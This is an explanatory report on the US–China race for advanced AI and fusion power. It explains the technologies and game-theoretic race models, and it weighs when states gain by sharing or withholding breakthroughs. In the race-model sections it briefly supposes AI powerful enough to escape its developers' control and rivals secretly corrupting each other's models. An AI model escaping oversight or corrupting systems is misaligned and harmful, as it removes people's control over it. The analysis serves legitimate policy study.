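# The race between the United States and China for advanced AI and fusion power, and whether it leads to sharing or secrecy

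## The two technologies and what it means to be first

The United States and China are competing to be first with two technologies. Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, or comes close to it. Fusion power is electricity from the reaction that heats the Sun. AI products are already on sale worldwide, but nobody has yet sold fusion electricity. American officials speak openly of a race in both. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) sets the aim to "lead the global race to commercialize fusion energy", and the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, names China among the countries trying to commercialize it first.

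### The ingredients of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Nobody has settled on a more precise boundary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists the competing definitions. Some people count the computation used in training, others compare a model's abilities with those of its rivals, and a few dismiss the term as hype. The safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That wording is nearly circular, but it usefully implies that the frontier moves as models improve. A model can fall behind without changing, so a country that leads in AI has to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

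US officials now often write "superintelligence" where they used to write "AI." The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to describe software for designing enzymes and running particle accelerators. These research tools are powerful but much narrower than the name suggests.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. A later stage, post-training, adjusts them further by rewarding good answers to particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces progress to three inputs. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that do the arithmetic. Data is the text, images and artificial examples used in training. Algorithms are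 the methods researchers develop to get more out of the same chips and data. For the largest models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which compounds to more than six hundredfold in four years.

Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or know-how abroad. In AI they focus heavily on chips, because a government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can stop an idea. Whether the controls work depends partly on how researchers develop better algorithms, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) sets out considerations on both sides. Better algorithms let a country reach a given capability with fewer chips, which weakens the controls. But researchers have to run experiments to find and check a better algorithm, and some of those experiments involve training large models, so a shortage of chips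 also slows the search for better algorithms.

Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. A company can keep that file on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or it can publish it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private hardware and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Selling access to a private model still helps competitors to some degree, because they can send it many questions and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation. The copy usually falls short of the original, but making it costs far less than repeating the original research.

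### How fusion works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy, whereas today's nuclear power stations split heavy nuclei. Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, are the easiest pair to fuse, and the first fusion power systems will probably run on them. Fusing them produces a helium nucleus and a fast neutron. Because nuclei repel one another, the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and contact with a wall would cool it at once.

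Engineers have two main ways of confining the hot fuel, or plasma. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma with magnetic fields. Coils produce a field that runs the long way round the ring, and an electric current through the plasma produces another that runs the short way. Together the two fields keep the plasma off the walls. In the laser method, lasers heat the shell of a tiny fuel capsule so violently that the shell flies off and drives the rest inward, and the fuel fuses in less than a billionth of a second, before it can scatter. According to the Congressional Research Service, private investors have put nearly ten times as much into magnetic designs as into the laser family and all other concepts together.

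The choice of fusion method affects secrecy. The National Ignition Facility in California, the leading laser fusion machine, exists mainly to help the United States maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. Tokamak research has no comparable military purpose.

Besides heating its fuel, a fusion power plant has to make its own tritium, which decays within years and hardly exists in nature. It has to do this by letting neutrons strike lithium in a "blanket" around the plasma. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), the plan behind the June announcement, states that nobody has yet built and validated such a blanket, and that it is still unknown whether existing materials can survive the neutron damage inside a working plant. Almost every developer has these problems, whatever its machine looks like. They are natural candidates for joint work because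 two rivals could test blanket materials together without revealing their reactor designs.

### Why a gain above 1 is not electricity

Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion power released divided by the power used to heat the fuel. The National Ignition Facility passed Q = 1 in December 2022, and its record shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a Q of about 4.1. No magnetic machine has reached Q = 1.

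These numbers leave out most of the electricity used, because the lasers draw a few hundred megajoules from the grid to deliver those two megajoules. The Department of Energy's rule of thumb for a laser power plant is that laser efficiency multiplied by gain should be about 10. Its near-term target for a prototype laser is an efficiency above 10%. At 10%, the gain would have to be about 100, or about 24 times the present record.

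For a tokamak the quantity that matters commercially is engineering gain, electricity out divided by electricity in. Round numbers show how far it lies from Q. Suppose the heating equipment turns 40% of its electricity into heat in the plasma, and the turbines turn 40% of the plant's heat back into electricity. One unit of heat put into the plasma then costs 2.5 units of electricity. It yields Q units of fusion heat and comes back out itself, so the turbines make 0.4 × (Q + 1) units of electricity. Dividing one by the other gives

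engineering gain = 0.16 × (Q + 1).

At Q = 1 the plant makes 0.32 units of electricity for every unit it uses. It breaks even a little above Q = 5. At Q = 10 the figure is 1.76, not counting the electricity used by the magnets, pumps and cooling plant. This fits the department's own estimates of a Q above 10 for a 50-megawatt pilot plant, and possibly above 25 for a plant of about 300 megawatts, the size utilities usually build for round-the-clock supply.

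Physicists care about a different threshold, Q = 5. The helium nuclei carry about a fifth of the energy of each reaction and can heat the plasma from within, so at Q = 5 the fusion reactions supply as much heat as the outside equipment does. Above that point the plasma is "burning", and nobody has yet studied a burning plasma in a magnetic machine. Q = 1 is the milestone most likely to make headlines, but the department expects reaching it to add little to what physicists learned from older machines that came just short of it.

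Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, intends to demonstrate net fusion energy soon. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), posted on the company's blog in August, says that its SPARC tokamak will start "in coming months" and is designed for a gain above 10. SPARC will not generate electricity, but ARC, the power plant planned to follow it, is meant to.

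### Three ways of being first

A country can be first to a laboratory result, first to a working product, or first to build at scale, and the same country may not be first in all three.

In AI, the research result and the product have already come from different organisations in the same country. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, built on it and in November 2022 released ChatGPT, the first chatbot with a mass audience. Scale in AI depends mostly on chips, data centres and power supply, so a country with slightly weaker models could still run far more of them.

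The United States has won the laboratory race in fusion with lasers, but no country has yet won it with tokamaks or turned fusion into a commercial product. The Department of Energy distinguishes a "first-of-a-kind" plant, which proves that the design can run, from an "nth-of-a-kind" plant, which a manufacturer has built often enough to know what it costs. Most of the economic value lies in the later plants. Solar power is an uncomfortable precedent for Washington. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but Chinese factories now make most of the world's panels.

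The two technologies also differ in how long a lead lasts. A lead in AI can be short, because weights are easy to copy and distillation doesn't require access to them. Even a few months might matter, though, since a company may use its best model to help build the next one. A fusion design is harder to copy, because the buyer of a blueprint still needs magnets, a tritium supply and a trained workforce. But the tenth country to build a fusion plant would get electricity as useful as the first country's.

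### AI for fusion, and fusion for AI

The United States is combining the two technologies in the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade by joining supercomputers, laboratory equipment, data and AI models in one platform. In February 2026 the Department of Energy put fusion on its list of 26 challenges for the programme. The fusion part is called the AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform.

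Some AI tools for fusion research already work. Simulating turbulence at the edge of a plasma can take hours. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained neural networks on such simulations and on experiments, and the networks return an approximate answer in a fraction of a millisecond, up to 100 million times faster. Other researchers used AI to predict and avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over the plasma, in South Korea's KSTAR tokamak. In October 2026 the Department of Energy gave a team led by Commonwealth an award to build a "digital twin" of SPARC, a simulation in which engineers can test operating plans before risking the machine.

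However, a network trained on old plasmas may be unreliable for new kinds, such as burning plasmas in a tokamak. The environmental group Clean Air Task Force raises a similar objection in *The Genesis Mission aims to accelerate fusion energy* (2026), arguing that without new test facilities the platform will lack fusion data to learn from. The need for data also makes national ambitions dependent on allies. KSTAR is Korean, and an open fusion database led by the US company General Atomics includes results from the British MAST experiment alongside American ones.

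Progress on the platform has been uneven. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the department first showed it publicly in July, after several delays, and planned to give around 278 teams access. By November, industry had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, but both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the department, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

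Some hope that fusion will in turn supply electricity for AI. Data centres in the United States used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, and some projections show that doubling or tripling by 2028. Technology companies have responded in part by signing contracts for fusion power, which is not yet available.

Microsoft was the first company to arrange to buy fusion power. On 10 May 2023 Helion (2023), a company in Washington State that uses pulsed magnetic fields instead of a tokamak, announced that it would supply Microsoft from a plant due online by 2028, reaching 50 megawatts or more after a year of ramping up. Helion (2025) began work on the site in July 2025 and said it was still on track for that date. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the company had since removed from its website the prediction that the plant would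 produce electricity by 2028, and now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining them. A Helion director said publicly that full power would come "in no universe" in 2028. Because the 2023 announcement allowed a year for ramping up, late full power is a smaller slip than no longer predicting electricity by 2028.

There are also doubts about the physics. Helion once expected its Polaris prototype to show net electricity as early as 2024 but now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", a much weaker goal. Two plasma physicists, Timothée Nicolas and Karl Lackner, published papers in 2026 that question whether the method can overcome its energy losses. Helion answers that its machine recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates assume, and does so before the fuel cools. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Helion publishes much less about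 its research than its competitors do, an example of commercial secrecy that does not involve a foreign rival.

Google's agreement is bigger and later. On 30 June 2025, Google agreed to buy 200 megawatts, half the output of Commonwealth's first ARC plant in Chesterfield County, Virginia. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google deal helps propel CFS fusion energy onto the grid* schedules the plant for the early 2030s. Nuclear News' *Google announces power purchase agreement with Commonwealth Fusion* (2025) notes that Google did not say what the power was for, though its press release mentioned emissions from data centres.

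Neither contract has delivered any power. Even if both deliver in full, their 250 megawatts would be a little over 1% of the roughly 20 gigawatts that American data centres drew on average in 2023. Fusion will not decide the AI race of the next few years, though AI might well affect the fusion race. That possibility gives a government that leads in AI another reason to consider who else gets to use it.

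### Who has something to share

The two governments set the rules and pay for much of the basic science, but they control only part of the technology. In the United States, private companies own the frontier AI models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead, and are building the largest new fusion machines. China's AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also commercial firms, but state bodies such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China National Nuclear Corporation run its main tokamaks.

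American allies supply things that the United States cannot easily replace. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and Britain, Japan, Germany and Canada have fusion test facilities that the Department of Energy plans to use. Russia matters much less than it did in 1971, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, it accounted for about half of the world's spending on fusion. It remains a partner, alongside the United States and China, in ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

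They can share published methods, model weights, magnets, chips or experimental data. Withholding any of these affects many others besides the two parties. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller AI developers catch up with the frontier, assumes that better hardware and algorithms benefit everyone, but acknowledges that catching up could slow substantially if the leading companies kept their advances to themselves. Each government or company with a breakthrough has to choose whether to share it and, if so, whether to share it with the whole world, with a rival, or only with a bloc, a group of states that exchange technology on better terms than they offer outsiders.

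## Race models: how competition changes the risks that rivals accept

Fear of losing can push a careful developer to take risks that it would never take without rivals. Most mathematical models of this effect in AI build on a short report from 2013. Later authors have mostly changed one or two of its assumptions and found that some of its conclusions depend on them.

### Capability minus caution

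Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

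A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with caution. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal, and how much each one skimps on safety decides who wins.

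The simplest version assumes that no team knows any capability, even its own. That sounds odd, but it resembles the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their budgets and staff but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, so it overtakes its best rival if it was behind by less than ε, which has probability ε/μ. Overtaking turns a payoff of s(1 − e) into one of s, a gain of se. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now ε more likely. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice alone, the gain and the cost balance:

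se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

This matches the formula in the 2013 report. With μ = 1, two bitter enemies (n = 2, e = 1) choose s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If their enmity falls to 0.5, they choose s = 1 and there is no disaster. Four bitter enemies choose s = 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three times in four. Because the formula multiplies n by e, halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

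Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams and lowering enmity, for instance by sharing technologies or discoveries. They assume that sharing makes the receiving team less hostile, since their equations don't include this effect.

### When knowing more is dangerous

In the report's model, the risks teams take depend on what they know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones, since safety rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 1. If the teams know each other's capabilities too, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. Let s be the leader's safety level and e the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which would earn it at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win earns it s(1 − e). It gives up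 when the second amount is at least as large, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e, and a narrow lead forces it to take large risks.

For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
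| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. Compared with secrecy, openness nearly triples the risk between bitter enemies when skill matters a lot, but lowers it between milder rivals of similar skill. With private knowledge, a reckless winner emerges only if both teams are weak, whereas with public knowledge a close race is enough. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close in skill.

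This result is about knowing how capable a rival is, for example from a published test score. It doesn't cover publishing an AI model's weights, because that makes the rival more capable, and capabilities are fixed in the 2013 model.

### Luck, and the chance to respond

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a better score only raises a state's chance of winning. A number called decisiveness sets how steeply that chance rises. In the example they plot, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that value, a lead equal to a tenth of the score a state loses by being fully safe gives it a 65% chance of winning. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a state's chances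 only a little, and rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less hard. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that the race gets more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster.

Their historical cases illustrate the mechanism. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. Sputnik is their example of a close race that became public, and the United States sped up then as well. But they offer only four cases for four combinations of secrecy and distance, which is much too few to test the model.

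A laggard's behavior also depends on the leader's hostility. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states racing to use risky technologies, a laggard that faces a moderately hostile leader, or that isn't very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

In the 2013 model and the version with luck, each side makes its safety choice once, so neither can reward restraint or punish cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance a technology until they decide to stop for good, with disaster possible as long as either continues. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival were standing still. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. When each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

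Faster detection doesn't always help, though. A firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops has a reason to wait and stop second. At moderate levels of trust, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Risk arises when the best AI model gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's newest model stays hidden for a time, as it does before a release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

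This seems to contradict the 2013 result, but teams use the information differently. In a race with a single choice, a team can use what it learns about a rival only to judge how tempting it is to gamble. Once rivals can respond to each other, a team can also use it to judge whether the other side is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but suggest that both models might apply to the United States and China.

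### What a common rule changes

Regulation can affect the race directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Naudé and Dimitri in which taxes on the technology and public procurement encourage cooperation within one country. Gan (2026) asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* how much faster three competing labs go than they would under one rule that applied to all of them.

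He compares the two by asking how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before anyone accepts it. Under a shared rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers the hazard by 0.25%, which offsets the loss from getting the benefits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 points offset the same loss, 0.5 arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 arise because delay lets a rival win the commercial prize. In his calibration, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that beats the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The shared rule lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

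Those figures are hypothetical. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the pull of the prize so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows what would have to drive labs if they raced, but it isn't evidence that they do.

In his model, publishing research lowers the chance of catastrophe much more than audits that don't limit the labs' speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for audits of this kind. Raising every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder. If every lab instead released its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger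 that its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

This is the clearest formal argument for openness in AI, but it assumes more openness than labs usually practice. Labs release late and keep some work private, which brings back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. If American labs published everything, Chinese labs could read it too, and the race between the two countries would continue unless Chinese labs also published everything.

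### How big the prize has to be

Some models strip the choice down until the role of the prize is plain. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two equal countries choose between a normal programme and an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both pay c, the expected damage from war, misuse or loss of control. Accelerating alone therefore pays when

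(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.2. If c is 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is 2, it is stable for both to accelerate or for both to hold back, and the difficulty is agreeing on the better outcome.

In a repeated version of the game, each round may produce the decisive technology, and ordinary AI keeps earning money in the meantime. If the technology is probably many rounds away, and careful development earns more until then than a mutual race does, each side can hold back because the other would respond to a breach by accelerating for good. This threat weakens when the two sides believe the technology is close. Estimates of its arrival have been getting shorter, which makes restraint harder in this model.

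*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a disaster can be worse than losing. Each of two states either pauses or races, and a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. If its rival pauses, a state will also pause once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If its rival races, it will pause only once a disaster is about 8.9 times as bad. These thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the benefits. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard takes the chance to race.

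The risks that rivals accept then depend largely on whether being first brings a decisive advantage. The argument that it does starts from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. The leading state might then find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so cancel its rival's nuclear deterrent.

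*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the doubts. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Even brilliant designs take time to procure and manufacture. Espionage and the ease of distillation might also make any lead short-lived.

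No one has observed an intelligence explosion, so there is little evidence to settle this. The answer may not matter much for predicting behaviour, because the e and the A − B in the equations represent what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. A government that wants less racing therefore has some reason to convince its rival that losing would be bearable.

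### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that the prize is enormous, but argue that a superpower would disable a rival's project before it produced a vastly stronger AI, because such an AI would be a danger whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. They argue that if both sides expect this, neither will try for a monopoly, and they call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

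Rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects in ways ranging from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. The American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a precedent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a standoff based on the threat of sabotage as a possible default, but says it is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

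Both conditions are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and hard to imagine either country bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Governments may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. But Rendall and colleagues grant that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see a rival's AI advancing very rapidly.

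The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can watch each other, but it also gives a state that expects to be targeted strong reason to hide its best project and scatter its chips.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for such a programme are also reasons against it. It makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and if states act rationally to survive. But if both are true, a rival has grounds to go to war before it loses. Developers would also be rushing to build something powerful enough to escape their control, and whoever kept control would have enough power to undermine liberal democracy at home. They conclude that the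 race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only because neither trusts the other to hold back.

Supporters of racing reply that the leader can use its lead to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that safety research most needs time to study AI at each level of ability before the next level arrives, and that racing uses up this time. A leader with a comfortable margin could still stop to do this research, but a leader with a rival close behind could not, and supporters say a close race is what they fear.

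Abraham and colleagues raise a stronger objection. In their model, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust depends on whether the danger, c, exceeds the gain from accelerating. They treat c as separate from the prize, A. If both governments think the prize outweighs the danger, they race, and telling them to prefer restraint changes nothing. Katzke and Futerman in effect deny that the two can be separated, since the power that makes the prize so large also makes war and loss of control likely. If they are right, the danger grows with the prize, and a bigger prize need not mean more racing. Abraham and colleagues list this link among the extensions they left for later work.

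A trust dilemma can still end in a race, because each side accelerates if it expects the other to. Restraint therefore requires some way for each side to check what the other is doing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, dismissed the hope of a safety treaty as "fanciful". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, tries to rebut the passage where he says this. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) avoid this dispute in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course the technology takes.

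### The fusion prize

Armstrong and colleagues say that their model fits other technology races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. Fusion power mostly doesn't fit that description. A fusion plasma that touches the wall cools and the reaction stops, so a careless builder may wreck its own machine but won't bring disaster on its rivals. Losing also does little harm, because a country that comes second still gets the electricity. If e, the enmity between teams, is 0.1, the 2013 formula gives full safety even with ten teams in the race.

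Coming second may even be better. Abraham and colleagues note that a second-mover advantage would change their game, and one is easy to imagine in fusion, where the first plant costs the most and everyone learns from it which materials fail. If B is larger than A, the gain from accelerating is negative, and each country would like the other to pay for the first plant. The danger is then that both delay, and the natural remedy is to split the cost of the early machines, or at least of the blanket and materials tests that everybody needs.

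However, B depends partly on policy. A leader that refused to supply latecomers with parts, tritium or training would widen the gap between A and B and make fusion more like AI. It might do so if it cared about relative gains, meaning how much more it got than its rival.

Fusion rivals would also find it easier to watch each other, because a power plant takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas an AI company can keep its best model on its own servers for months. The long lag that makes restraint fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's second model is therefore mostly absent in fusion, although a company can still conceal how well its plasma performs.

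Some participants see more to gain from winning than others do. A private company that comes second may lose its investors and customers, so it has a reason to keep its results secret even if publishing them would benefit the country as a whole. Laser fusion also has military uses, so a government willing to buy a rival's power plant might still refuse to share laser fusion research.

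## When a state gains by sharing a breakthrough and when by withholding it

Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing discoveries to lower enmity between rivals, but their model holds every team's capability fixed, so it leaves out governments' worry that sharing will strengthen a rival. Whether a government shares depends on what it gains, what the other side gains, and how much it minds the difference between the two.

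### A formula for relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this trade-off into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from cooperating, W is its partner's gain, and k, which is above zero, measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. U is what the deal is worth to the state after allowing for that. Grieco was responding to theorists who thought international institutions could help states overcome their mistrust. He argued that a state may refuse a deal that would make it richer, because a partner that gains much more could turn the difference into military or bargaining power.

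Suppose a government has a new manufacturing method. Keeping it secret counts as 0 for both sides, while sharing it would bring the government 4 and its partner 10, a gap of 6. The value of sharing to the government is U = 4 − 6k, where k is the weight it gives to that gap. If k = 0.2, U = 2.8 and the government shares the method. If k = 0.8, U = −0.8 and it withholds the method, even though that means giving up a gain of 4. The decision changes at k = 4/6, or about 0.67.

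Changing the gains can change the answer as easily as changing k. If the partner gives back something worth 2, the gains become 6 and 8, and U is 4.4 even at k = 0.8. A government also loses little by sharing a method its partner would soon discover anyway. If receiving it early brings the partner only 5 instead of 10, U is 3.2 at the same k.

Nobody can measure k directly, and with a suitable value the formula will fit almost any past decision. The formula can predict decisions only if there is an independent reason to expect k to be high or low. Robert Powell looks for one in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), which uses a simple game to connect a state's concern about relative gains to its situation, instead of assuming that some states simply care more. On this view, k should be high when a partner could use its gain to attack or coerce, and low otherwise.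 That would make k high for AI that finds weaknesses in military software and for laser fusion, which is linked to weapons research, and low for the blanket of a tokamak.

### Inside and outside a bloc

If the United States has a k of 0.2 towards Japan and 0.8 towards China, it will share the method in the example with Japan and withhold it from China, which is the basic logic of a bloc. But at k = 0.2, U turns negative once the ally gains more than six times as much as the giver, so a state will sometimes withhold a method even from an ally.

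Companies often judge the same deal differently than governments do. A chipmaker cares about its revenue and much less about what the buyer's country does with the chips, so its k is close to zero and it will usually want to sell. An export control in effect replaces the company's k with the government's.

In 1991 Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. With only two states, a partner's larger gain is a pure loss of position, but with more, a state that gains a little less than its partner still gains ground on every state outside the deal. If the example includes a third state that gets nothing, and the government compares itself with the average of the other two, that average is 5. The gap then falls from 6 to 1, and U is 3.2 even at k = 0.8.

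Others dispute how widely this result applies. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. Mosher's *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) argues that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research project database, contends that the result fails for public goods, which nobody can be kept from using.

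If the government publishes its method, making it a public good, the third state also gains 10, the average returns to 10, and U returns to −0.8. Snidal's argument therefore supports sharing within a closed group much better than publication. It also applies better to fusion than to AI, because several countries have serious fusion programmes and a leader has several others to compare itself with. In AI, the two leaders mainly compare themselves with each other, which is close to the two-state case.

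### What the giver gets back

Rivals sometimes share because a project costs too much for one of them to fund alone. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the International Space Station and ITER as examples in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* In the formula, each partner's contribution raises the other's V, and the gap stays small.

A shared danger can also give a state reason to share a breakthrough. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, so the United States gained a good deal by sharing the designs, and the devices added nothing to Soviet firepower. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

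Sharing can also win markets, because a state's companies get a head start in every country that adopts an international standard they wrote. World Trade Organization rules push members to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese actors have used these rules to hold foreign companies in China to telecommunications standards that those actors had largely shaped, but call such misuse the exception.

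In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) describes how a company can profit by giving away an idea that makes something else it sells more valuable. A mining company that shares a technique, for example, still earns money from its own ore after competitors copy the technique. Similarly, an AI developer could give away a model and sell the computing power to run it, and a fusion company could publish a plant design and sell the magnets.

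Publishing also helps a laboratory recruit researchers, who want their peers to see their work, and it lets outsiders check results. Bostrom thinks outside checking helps safety more than performance. A developer soon finds out if its AI is less capable than it hoped, but it can wrongly believe for a long time that the AI is safe.

Withholding a breakthrough gives a state time before its rivals catch up, which matters most when the state can use the breakthrough to make the next one. A state may also want to keep a breakthrough secret because it has military uses. Finally, a state can offer to share a secret in exchange for a concession, but not once it has published the breakthrough.

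*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a trade in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

Paying a laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard can take a lump sum and go on racing. If the leader pays by instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to be a threat, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

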